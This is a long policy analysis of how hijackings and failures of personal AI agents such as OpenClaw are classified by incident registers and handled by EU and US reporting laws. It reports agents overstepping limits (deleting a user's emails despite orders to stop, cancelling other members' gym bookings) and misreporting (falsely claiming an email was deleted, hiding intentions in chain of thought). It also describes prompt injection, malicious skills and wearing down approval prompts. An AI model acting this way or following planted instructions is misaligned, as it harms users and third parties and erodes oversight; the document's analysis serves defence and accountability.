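The OECD's monitor takes its cases from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies groups of articles about the same event. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents or hazards. GPT-4o also labels each article, and the event gets the most common label. Another model then writes the title, summary, harm types and affected groups from three of the articles. These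 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the OECD may have replaced them since.

The OECD does not independently verify the news articles and warns that the monitor may contain errors. Each OpenClaw entry marks its summary and the reason for its label as AI-generated. The underlying articles are ordinary journalism, so readers can check an entry against them.

### Four OpenClaw entries

The monitor labelled all four of these events as incidents.

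| Event | Harm types | Who was affected | Main reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked keys | Economic or property | Business | Scams through hijacked accounts, and exposed information |
| Files stolen by malware | Rights | Consumers | Theft of stored credentials |
| Dating profiles made without consent | Rights, reputational | Other | Use of a real person's photos |
| Hijacking by websites | Economic or property, rights, reputational | Workers, business | Unauthorised control, and reported malware campaigns |

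The leaked keys are the clearest case of exposure counted as harm. The summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* describes more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked keys and other sensitive data, but it does not establish that a stranger collected the keys from each one. The entry also mentions scams, which would be realised harms, but it does not identify a victim or give the amount lost. Someone may well have lost money to a scam, but that would not show that every exposed installation led to a loss.

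The same entry is also inconsistent. Its stated reason is that the event violated users' rights and harmed communities, but it lists the harm type as economic and business as the only affected group. A researcher searching the monitor for OpenClaw failures that violated consumers' rights would miss it.

The evidence of harm is better in the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data*. Malware took the agent's settings, keys and memory logs, so their owners lost some privacy. The entry correctly describes impersonation as a possible result of the theft. But the agent only stored the files, and the malware would presumably have stolen them from any other program that kept them in the same place. The OECD's definition allows for indirect links, so the label is defensible, but the theft was not necessarily a takeover. It would become one if the thief used the keys to give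 the agent orders.

In the OECD monitor's entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, the facts, the reason given and the harm types are consistent. OpenClaw made dating profiles and talked to people on users' behalf, sometimes without the users' knowledge, and at least one fake profile used a real person's photos. That person suffered an actual harm, a form of impersonation, though no attacker appears in the entry. The monitor labels the victim "Other", which is uninformative, but its remaining options for a third party are not much better.

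The hijacking entry makes the strongest claim of the four with the weakest support. The ClawJacked flaw let a malicious website take control of an OpenClaw agent running on the visitor's computer. According to the OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents*, attackers exploited the flaw "in the wild", meaning against real users, and the harm was realised because documented malware campaigns used it. The entry does not name a campaign or a victim.

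A second entry suggests how the claim may have arisen. One of its articles covered both ClawJacked and the malicious skills on ClawHub, and the model's reason for labelling that article gives the two as a joint cause of theft. Criminals did spread malware through ClawHub, but a malicious skill works without ClawJacked. The model may have mistaken evidence of the ClawHub attacks for evidence that ClawJacked was used. Attackers may have used ClawJacked too, but the entry is poor evidence that they did.

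### Accidents and attacks in one entry

That second entry, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, combines an agent that deleted emails by mistake with ClawJacked and the malicious skills. Of its five articles, two are mainly about the deletions, two are about hijacking and malicious skills, and one is an interview about OpenClaw in robots, which the model classified as reporting no harm. The reason given for the whole entry is identical to the one for a single article, and it doesn't mention ClawJacked.

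Counting such entries undercounts some events and overcounts others. One entry here combines several unrelated events, while ClawJacked appears in two entries. The OECD's method makes some of these errors likely. A language model groups events, and the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to start a new entry.

Two other OECD entries have similar problems. *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption* (2026) groups deleted data and failures after software updates with security flaws. According to the summary of *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), researchers confirmed active exploitation, but the reason given for its label refers to a demonstration by researchers. The monitor had also counted the Gemini calendar experiment as an incident.

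A user whose agent deleted their mail needs a backup. If a website hijacked the agent, the user needs to replace their keys and warn their contacts. An entry that combines these two kinds of incident can still alert a regulator to trouble with OpenClaw, which is part of the monitor's purpose, but it doesn't show how many people an attacker has harmed.

### The AI Incident Database

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. It calls a danger that has not yet produced such an event an "issue". Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They use words such as "reportedly" in incident titles because the database records allegations without deciding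 whether each is true.

A near harm is an event that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. In one of the guide's examples, a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned someone's voice. An event usually doesn't count as a near harm if the system's own safeguard contains the danger. The OECD would class the bank employee's case as a hazard, at least if nobody was otherwise harmed. Totals from the two registers are therefore not comparable, even when both follow their own rules.

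The AI Incident Database records OpenClaw's accidents and attacks separately. On its page for *OpenClaw users*, the malicious skills are Incident 1368 and Summer Yue's trouble with her inbox is Incident 1542. According to the title of Yue's record, the agent tried to delete her emails despite her orders to stop. Axios reported that it deleted files from her Mac, and the OECD's merged entry, which doesn't name her, refers to deleted emails and hard drive data. If she stopped the agent before it destroyed anything, the event would still count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, but the OECD should classify it as a hazard.

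Neither that page nor the AI Incident Database's page on OpenClaw lists the exposed control panels, the stolen settings files, the dating profiles or ClawJacked. Nobody may have submitted them, or editors may have classed some as issues rather than incidents or filed them under other names, so their absence isn't evidence that they were harmless.

Human-edited records can also leave it unclear whether users were harmed. The record on malicious skills lists OpenClaw users, organisations using OpenClaw and "privacy" as harmed or nearly harmed. It describes researchers' analysis of the skills, which found that some stole keys, but it doesn't identify any particular person who lost anything. Because one field covers both harmed and nearly harmed parties, readers can't tell which group the users belong to.

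The database records harm to third parties more clearly than harm to users. In Incident 1642, an agent found that it could cancel other gym members' bookings, and it removed one member from a waiting list while testing this. The record lists that member among the harmed. It also lists "AI agent system users", but that label doesn't show whether the agent's own user was harmed.

### CSET and harm that nobody can see

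The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a stricter framework for analysing cases in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's summary, an AI harm under this framework must have four elements: someone or something that was harmed, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. Some incidents in the database lack at least one of these elements.

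CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) also separates tangible harm, which is observable, verifiable and definitive, from intangible harm. Maria's missing €900 is clearly tangible, while her distress and the false reassurance would be intangible. Her copied letters are harder to classify, because a log could prove that someone copied them, but the loss of privacy can't be observed in the same way.

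Separating tangible from intangible harm lets a reader see how much of a case rests on losses that somebody can check. But a takeover can do most of its damage in ways that are hard to check. A total of tangible harms would leave out, for example, the harm to a man whose letters a stranger spent a month reading. Atherton and McGregor list psychological harm, reputational injury and interference with civil liberties alongside physical injury and financial loss. Their list covers the man's case but gives less indication of how strong the evidence is.

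CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the number of incidents with CSET classifications as 214. CSET never applied its framework to OpenClaw, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from the rules of the AI Incident Database and CSET, except for the recorded email case.

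| Event | OECD's monitor | AI Incident Database | CSET framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked keys | Incident | An issue, unless someone used the keys | Possible harm at most, with a doubtful link to the agent's behaviour |
| Files stolen by malware | Incident | Unclear, since the malware needed no AI | Probably not an AI harm, because the agent did nothing |
| Dating profile with a real person's photos | Incident | Incident | Intangible harm |
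| ClawJacked | Incident | An issue, unless someone documents an attack | Possible harm, or actual harm if an attack occurred |
| Emails deleted by mistake | Incident, merged with attacks | Incident, recorded separately | Tangible harm if the emails were lost |

In the classification fields shown by the AI Incident Database, CSET requires only that a specific victim could in theory be identified, so nobody has to know the victim's name. This suits agent cases well, because researchers often withhold names, as Claroc did with the people behind Muse's shared pages.

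Hoffmann's later work for CSET, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), sorts incidents by how the harm came about. It identifies six mechanisms and separates attacks on AI systems from AI failures. Under this scheme, the OECD's merged entry would need at least two labels. Hoffmann also warns that the AI Incident Database relies on journalism and so overrepresents events that attract attention. For agents, it probably includes too many unusual incidents, such as those involving dating profiles, and too few email thefts that attract little notice.

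### Owner-Harm and the user as victim

Researchers who test agents have made their own lists. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that existing safety tests concentrate on agents that help criminals hurt other people, and neglect agents that hurt their own owners. They define the owner as whoever deploys the agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. The agent harms its owner if

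U(s′) < U(s₀)

and at least one of its actions caused the change. Here s₀ is the state of affairs before the agent acted, s′ is the state afterwards, and U measures how good each state is for the owner. If an attacker manipulated the agent into acting, the harm is "indirect".

Zhang and Jiang then list eight categories:

- **Credential leak:** the agent gives away passwords, keys or tokens.
- **Infrastructure exposure:** it reveals or weakens the owner's computer systems.
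- **Privacy exposure:** it sends personal or confidential data to the wrong people.
- **Inner circle leak:** it betrays sensitive relationships, such as a client list.
- **Asset destruction:** it deletes or corrupts data irreversibly.
- **Exfiltration via tools:** it smuggles data out through tools it is allowed to use.
- **Hijacking:** an attacker gains lasting control using the owner's identity, credentials or access.
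- **Unauthorised autonomy:** it takes important actions without the confirmation they require.

The examples come mostly from companies, but several categories also apply to private individuals. For example, an agent that tells a woman's colleagues about her divorce could be an inner circle leak. Zhang and Jiang also point out that an action that is harmless for one owner can harm another. Forwarding a letter to an accountant is routine if the accountant works for the owner, but it is a leak if the accountant works for the owner's former husband.

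Impersonation falls only under hijacking, which requires lasting control, so a single false message sent because of one planted instruction doesn't quite fit. No category covers deceiving the owner. Such deception could still meet the general definition if it left the owner worse off. But the man whose agent secretly steered him to a hotel that paid for this got a good room at a fair price, so the definition doesn't count him as harmed unless U includes his interest in making his own choice.

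The gap also appears in tests. Zhang and Jiang ran a safety system on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which planted text tries to misdirect an agent. The system stopped 4 of 27 attacks. It could not stop an advertisement planted in a hotel description, because the agent only repeated the text and took no action for the system to block. On AgentHarm, which covers more general criminal requests, the same system caught all 176 harmful cases. A general language model did about equally well on both sets, detecting 62.7% and 59.3%, so harm to owners is not inherently undetectable. The large difference came mainly from the system's rules, which did not carry over to new tools.

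By definition, the scheme covers only harm to the owner, so the €900 taken from Maria counts as owner-harm but the €300 taken from her friend does not.

### AgentDoG's three questions

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a program that reviews the whole record of an agent's actions and diagnoses what went wrong. Its scheme classifies risks by where they came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. Many earlier lists put prompt injection beside unauthorised access, although unauthorised access is something the agent does as a result of prompt injection.

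For a bunq customer deceived by a two-cent payment, the risk source would be an instruction planted in material the assistant read, and the failure would be misleading output. The harm would be financial if the customer lost money, or a loss of privacy if they only gave away a password. The OECD's merged entry would have been much clearer if it had identified the risk source, failure and harm for each event.

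*AgentDoG* sorts harm into ten categories. The six closest to a user's losses are privacy, money, account security, physical health, psychological wellbeing, and reputation and relationships. The other four are fairness, public information, public services and poor performance by the agent. Impersonation would usually be counted under the harm it causes, such as a damaged friendship. The paper lists manipulation among the failures, as misleading information, but has no harm category for its effect on a person's freedom to choose. The hotel guest's case might fit under poor performance, which includes flawed conclusions and missed opportunities, but this would class a deliberate deception as bad service.

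In May, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) added categories for OpenClaw. The new causes and failures include confusion about who sent a message, contaminated memory, compromised skills, bypassed approvals and messages sent through the wrong channel. Ash accepting an impostor as Chris is an example of the first, and the planted notes in *MemHarmBench* are an example of the second. The one new category of harm covers compliance, legal and audit problems. These matter more to a company than to most private users, though a missing approval record could also leave a user unable to prove that someone else sent a message.

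Each unsafe case in the test data gets one main label for the source, one for the failure and one for the harm. This makes a program's answers easier to score, but it is a more serious limitation for describing a victim's experience. The harm in Maria's three days would be labelled either "financial" or "privacy", and either label would leave out most of what happened to her and her contacts.

### Microsoft's list of failures

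Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, adds seven: compromised add-ons and other components, redirected goals, false claims of authority between agents, visual attacks on agents that use a screen, contaminated sessions, abuse of plug-ins, and disclosure of how the agent works.

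Impersonation was already on the 2025 list. The new entry on authority between agents extends it to a compromised agent that lies to another agent about its identity or permissions. Both categories describe what went wrong in the system, so the list would help an engineer discover that an impostor could give Ash orders, but not work out how Ash's false accusation affected the person it named.

The bypassing of human approval, the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently, partly covers manipulation of the user. The testers sometimes wore people down with repeated requests, or split an action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft therefore recommends basing the approval request on the actions the agent is about to take, because the agent's own description may be misleading. That could have protected Maria if her hijacked agent had asked her to approve a false bill.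 It wouldn't have helped when the agent told her that everything was in order, because there was nothing to approve.

The table shows where the registers and research schemes put impersonation and manipulation. MITRE's User Harm category could include both but does not separate them.

| Scheme | An attacker writes as the user | The agent deceives its own user |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Reputational or rights harm, depending on the result | No harm type of its own |
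| AI Incident Database | Reputational injury or another resulting harm | Counts if it has a real consequence |
| CSET | Mostly intangible, unless someone loses money | Mostly intangible, unless someone loses money |
| Owner-Harm | Part of hijacking | No category |
| *AgentDoG* | Harm to reputation and relationships | A failure, with no matching harm |
| Microsoft | A failure | Partly covered by bypassed approval |

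### The records an investigation needs

These schemes can't classify an event correctly if nobody knows what the agent did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public incident reports usually lack the necessary evidence because it is private. A journalist seldom has the user's requests, the agent's browsing history or its chain of thought (the working notes a model writes while deciding what to do).

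Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as weak filtering of outside text. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. A successful prompt injection can involve all three, so finding the malicious page does not rule out a fault in the product.

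To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that run agents to keep this information and give it to investigators on request. The next table applies the idea to a case like Maria's.

| Question | Useful record | What it may leave open |
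|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order? | The user's requests and the full text of everything the agent read | Whether someone else was using the owner's phone |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, with its time, recipient, amount and result | What happened after the data left |
| Did the attacker leave anything behind? | Past and present versions of the agent's memory, with the origin of each note | Whether the user acted on a false note |
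| Did a thief use an account directly? | Login records from the mail service or bank | Who was behind an unfamiliar connection |
| What did the user believe? | The agent's answers and the approval screens it showed | Whether the user read them |
| Who else suffered? | Sent messages and the replies, plus the recipients' own accounts | Losses that nobody has noticed yet |

A tool call records an agent's request to another program, such as to send a payment. It is usually better evidence than the agent's later explanation. Someone reading a log of tool calls could have seen that Ash's claim to have deleted an email was false, and might have been able to tell whether Claude bought the gifts charged to Jason Weitzman.

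The agent's chain of thought can also help investigators, since it may show the agent treating an instruction in an email as its own task. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought led it to hide its intentions, so investigators should check the chain of thought against the agent's actions.

A log complete enough to prove what an attacker read is itself a risk, because it would contain much of the same private material, including letters from people who never used the agent. The agent's owner would need to store the log where neither the agent nor someone who has taken it over can change or delete it. Meta can do this for Muse's users, but most people who run OpenClaw at home would have to arrange it themselves.

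Even a perfect log of an agent's actions can miss a theft. When ordinary malware copied OpenClaw's files, the agent did not have to do anything, so its log might show nothing unusual. The evidence would be on the infected computer, and later in the records of any service where the thief used the stolen keys.

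## When the law requires a report

The AI incident registers depend mostly on press coverage and voluntary submissions, but some laws require a company to report an incident to an authority, the people affected, or both. In Maria's case, the duty depends mainly on who runs her agent and where she lives. The first four rows of the table assume she lives in the EU, and the last two assume she lives in California or New York.

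| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does Maria get a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if a company hosts the agent | The company | The data protection authority | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Yes |
| GDPR, if Maria runs the agent at home | Probably nobody | – | – | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Nobody | – | – | No |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Possibly the model's developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
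| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | No |
| State breach-notification laws | The company, if it hosts the agent | Maria, and sometimes state officials | 30 days for Maria's notice | Yes |

### Personal data breaches under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to someone seeing or obtaining it without authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Copying Maria's emails breached their confidentiality, and deleting her bank's alert breached its availability. A false note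 about her in the agent's memory would be a breach of integrity. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also raises this risk in its guidance on agents.

A security flaw is not by itself a breach. In one of the EDPB's examples, a web hosting company finds an error that lets any user open any other user's account details. If the company finds no evidence that anyone exploited the error, it may have no breach to report, though it may still have broken the GDPR's security rules. By the same reasoning, the ways out of Muse's virtual machines that Meta's engineers found would not have required a notice unless someone had used them.

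Exposure, such as data on a web page that anyone could open, is harder to classify. The EDPB's guidelines require a notice when someone loses a USB stick of unencrypted data, even if nobody can tell whether a stranger has read it. But the EDPB's reason is that the data is missing, which isn't true of data on a web page.

Under Article 33, the controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It should do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and give reasons if it takes longer. A controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. If Maria complains on Monday and the company confirms the takeover at noon on Tuesday, its notice is due by noon on Friday. It can send missing details later.

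The reporting deadline doesn't run from the attack, so an authority may hear about a takeover months after it began. However, the company must have ways of detecting breaches and must investigate promptly. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

### Whether Maria gets a notice

Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected. The breach must be likely to result in a high risk to them. The duty can apply before anyone suffers a loss, unlike many claims for damages in US federal courts since *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. Controllers should consider how severe the consequences could be and how likely they are. The factors include the kind and amount of data, how easily someone could identify the people in it, and whether those people are vulnerable.

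Maria's case should meet this threshold easily. The EDPB treats damage as likely when a breach involves health data, and considers a combination of personal data more sensitive than a single item. The risk also depends on who has the data. A letter sent by mistake to a regular supplier may pose little risk because the sender can trust the supplier to return it, but Maria's letters went to a thief. An analysis of another set of EDPB examples, published on the legal site JD Supra, concludes that the risk of identity theft is a key consideration. Years of someone's mail would create that risk even without the medical letters.

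The test can take account of circumstances that a general severity rating misses. Disclosing a name and address is usually harmless, but according to the guidelines, the consequences could be very severe if a birth parent learns an adoptive parent's name and address. The test would also account for the danger to a woman hiding from a violent former partner, if the company knows or asks about her situation. Another example in the guidelines is a list of customers who have paused deliveries while on holiday, which would help criminals. The holiday calendar that Claroc found among Muse's shared pages would help them in much the same way.

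The notice must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about it. It should also advise Maria on protecting herself. The EDPB warns against using a contact channel that the breach has compromised. This matters more for agents than for most products, because Maria's agent reads her mail and has already deleted one warning from her bank. While the attacker is still in control, an email about the takeover might not reach her. A phone call or a letter would be safer.

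Article 34 protects anyone whose data the breach affects, including people who aren't the company's customers. Many of Maria's correspondents could be entitled to a notice, especially the friend whom the attacker persuaded to pay €300. But the company would have to search Maria's mailbox to identify them, which would intrude further on everybody's privacy. If contacting people would take disproportionate effort, the company may use a public notice instead, as long as it informs them equally well. Maria's friends would recognise that the notice was about her only if it named her, so in practice most of them would depend on Maria to tell them.

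### Who is responsible for a hosted agent

The GDPR does not apply to a private person's purely personal or household activities. The law firm CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI* explains that this exemption frees the buyer of a household robot from the GDPR's obligations, but not a manufacturer that processes the data in its cloud. The same reasoning should apply to a hosted agent. This is more pressing now that OpenAI offers Dots in the European Economic Area.

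It is less certain that the company is a controller, because it could instead be a processor, which under the GDPR handles data on a controller's behalf. Linklaters, another law firm, reports that under the AEPD's guidance, a service that processes personal data to provide an agent's functions is typically a processor. That guidance is for organisations that deploy agents in their own work, and applying it to a private customer gives an odd result. A processor must tell the controller about any breach without first assessing the risk, so the company would have to tell Maria. But nobody would have to notify the authority, because Maria's household use is exempt.

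A company that sells agents to the public normally decides what data the agent stores, how long to keep the data and whether to use it for other purposes, such as improving the product. The company is therefore probably a controller for much of the data, whatever its terms call it. An authority would still have to consider each use of the data separately.

### When Maria runs the agent herself

If Maria runs OpenClaw on her own computer to manage her household, the exemption should cover her. She doesn't have to report the takeover to an authority or tell the people who wrote to her that a stranger has their messages. OpenClaw's developers wrote the software but don't hold her data, so they are neither controllers nor processors. The company that supplies the language model processes the text her agent sends it, but nobody has breached that company's security.

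Van de Sloot, in *Home is where the heart is*, explains that lawmakers exempted household activities partly because they thought these were unlikely to cause significant harm. That assumption was reasonable for an address book, but it is less convincing for a program that holds years of other people's letters and can message all of those people.

The limits of the exemption are also unclear. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that a home security camera filming a public street did not qualify. If Maria is a freelance translator whose agent also reads her clients' mail, that part of its work isn't purely personal, and she is probably a controller. She would then have 72 hours to notify the authority and would have to tell any client facing a high risk. Many people who use one mailbox for work and family probably don't know they could have these duties.

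Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, partly fills the gap. It requires manufacturers to tell cybersecurity authorities about flaws in their software that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. These duties were set to apply from September 2026. The act has lighter rules for some open-source projects and exempts others that are not commercial, so its effect on OpenClaw depends on how the project is organised. Even where the act applies, the report is about the software flaw, so there might be nothing to report if Maria had simply left her control panel open.

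### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49). The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
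- serious harm to property or the environment

The loss of €1,200 would hardly count as serious harm to property. The breach of rights fits the definition better, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and this kind of harm doesn't have to be serious to count. If poor security at the company let the attacker in, Maria's case could qualify. The OECD's definition, which also counts breaches of rights as harm, creates a similar difficulty.

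Article 73 requires a report only from providers of high-risk AI systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that they report to national market surveillance authorities. Jones Walker, another law firm, gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. Stand-alone systems count as high-risk if they are for particular fields, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services. An agent that sorts mail and pays household bills is not in any of these fields, but the same technology could well be high-risk if a company sold it for ranking job applicants.

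An amending regulation has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, less than a week before many of those rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 may formally apply already, because it is in a different chapter from the rules that define high-risk systems, but it can have little effect until those rules apply too.

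In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidelines and a reporting template for Article 73. It said it wanted to align the reporting system with the OECD's monitor and common reporting form. That would make incidents easier to compare, but it could also reproduce the form's omissions. For example, the form has no harm type for an agent that deceives its own user.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This is the AI Act duty most likely to apply to a personal agent. If Maria's agent followed planted instructions because of a weakness in such a model, the model's developer might have to report the breach of her rights,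 but Article 55 does not require anyone to tell her. The developer may not be the company that runs the agent, and may never learn about her case.

### California and New York

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident. Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds:

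- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The final law also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The harm in Maria's case was far below these thresholds. Her agent deceived someone, but the fourth category concerns a model that deceives its developer.

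The third category could apply to a takeover that harms one person, because it doesn't require a catastrophe. Suppose someone hijacks an agent, turns off a disabled woman's heating in winter and makes her seriously ill. The developer might have to report the incident if her illness counts as an injury and "loss of control" includes control by an outsider. AI researchers usually use that phrase for a model that nobody controls, so a developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover a hijacking.

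California gives developers 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents under either law, so Maria could file a report herself, but her case wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the public may not be able to see companies' reports in California. In New York, people harmed by a violation can't sue under the act, according to the risk and insurance publisher IRMI.

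Both laws could also be short-lived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would override state AI laws.

### State breach-notification laws

Every US state also has an older law requiring businesses to tell people about certain data breaches. These laws would help Maria much more than SB 53 would. They apply whether or not AI was involved, so a federal law overriding state AI laws might well leave them in place.

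Most of these laws apply only to listed types of data. California's list includes a person's name together with a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. It also includes an email address or username together with a password that opens an online account. If a company hosts Maria's agent, a breach that exposes her medical letters is therefore enough to require a notice. Since January 2026, the company has had 30 days from discovering the breach to send it. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice. New York's list has included medical information since March 2025, and the deadline for telling individuals there is also 30 days. Some other states leave medical information off their lists.

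These lists fit database records better than personal correspondence. If Maria's 4,000 emails were about her divorce and a quarrel with her sister, and contained no listed data, a company in California would not have to tell her that a stranger had copied them. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it covers any information about an identifiable person. An access token isn't literally a password, so a company might also argue that the theft of a token alone doesn't require a notice.

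The laws also generally apply to businesses and other organisations, so a Californian who runs OpenClaw for household use, like Maria in the EU, has no legal duty to warn her friends.

### Harms that no duty reaches

An attacker can impersonate a user without learning anything about them. Suppose an email contains instructions that make a man's agent insult his largest client, and he loses the client. The agent sends nothing to the attacker, and nobody obtains, changes or destroys any personal data, so there may well be no breach under the GDPR or state law. If the company that hosts the agent discovers the attack, it can fix the flaw without telling him what happened.

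In Maria's case the attacker also copied her mail, so the company has a duty to notify. It should then count the false messages among the consequences when it assesses the risk. So whether she learns of the impersonation depends largely on whether the attacker also took data.

Manipulation that causes no loss may not have to be reported. One example is the man whose agent recommended a hotel because of a planted note. If the note falsely recorded that he preferred the hotel, it altered personal data about him, and the company that hosts his agent may have had a breach of integrity. The controller must keep an internal record of every breach, however minor. But if he got a good room at a fair price, the risk to him would hardly be high, so the company would not have to tell him and probably wouldn't have to notify the authority. If the attacker altered only a general list of hotels, there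 may be no breach.

The law does not require anyone to correct what the attacker told other people. Even when Maria's friend is entitled to a notice that a stranger has copied her letters, the notice does not have to mention that the request for €300 was false.

### The case for wider duties and the case against

Existing reporting duties have produced some of the best evidence about harm to users. Meta's count of the people affected by the Instagram takeovers, for example, comes from a filing to Maine. No comparable count exists for takeovers of personal agents, and most of what is known about Muse's flaws comes from leaks and outside researchers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the aims of the AI Act's incident reports as early warning for authorities, accountability, timely correction and public trust. A notice to the user has a more immediate purpose, because it would let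 Maria cancel her tokens, call her bank and warn her friends before anyone else paid.

Opponents of wider reporting duties point to the cost, which EU lawmakers are now trying to reduce. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Supporters expected it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That figure also covers changes to rules on cookies, data sharing and AI, so it gives little idea of what breach reports cost. A company that hosts agents must investigate takeovers anyway, and once it knows whose agent an attacker controlled, telling that person should be fairly cheap. A small developer without a security team would find the investigation harder to afford.

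The Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their own position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. No obligation has changed yet, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

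The Commission's version would make little difference to Maria, whose risk is high anyway, but it would matter in cases near the threshold. At present the authority hears about breaches that the company considers only moderately risky, and it can disagree and order the company to tell the people affected. If companies had to report only high risks, the authority would often not know about these breaches, so it could not question the company's assessment.

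Over-reporting is a more serious objection. The EDPB keeps the threshold for telling individuals high partly to avoid "notification fatigue". Agents that read mail all day may encounter many planted instructions, and users who were notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices. A wider duty should therefore cover only attacks that succeeded. If the attack only made the agent favour one company's products, an entry in the user's activity log would be enough. A direct notice to the user makes sense when an outsider has used the agent to take data, contact people, move money or control something in the home.

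Reports could also reveal flaws before anyone has fixed them. That risk justifies keeping technical details confidential for a time, particularly for OpenClaw, because its owners have to install updates themselves and many will be slow to do so. But it is a weak reason to leave victims uninformed. Maria needs to know that someone controlled her agent, when, and what they did with it, and almost none of that would help another attacker.

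These arguments favour requiring companies that host agents to tell a user when an outsider has taken over the agent and done one of these things, whether or not the attack counts as a data breach. This narrow new duty would cover the man who lost his client, and a company in California would have to tell Maria about her copied emails even if they contained no listed data.

The same duty would not work for people who run their own agents. An owner may not notice the takeover, and the threat of a fine could discourage someone who has just been robbed from asking for help. A duty on businesses that can see part of the attack would be more practical. For example, the law could require a skill marketplace such as ClawHub to warn everyone who installed a skill that it later removed as malicious. The marketplace would need to keep a record of who installed each skill, which would slightly reduce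 users' privacy.

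## How severity is scored

A company that discovers a takeover has to judge how serious it is before deciding what to fix first and whom to tell. Security teams usually do this with a numerical score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard for software flaws, rates them from 0 to 10. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published a formula that rates a personal data breach by its likely effect on people. Both are older than products such as Muse and leave out much of what a hijacked agent can do to its user.

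### EchoLeak and its score of 9.3

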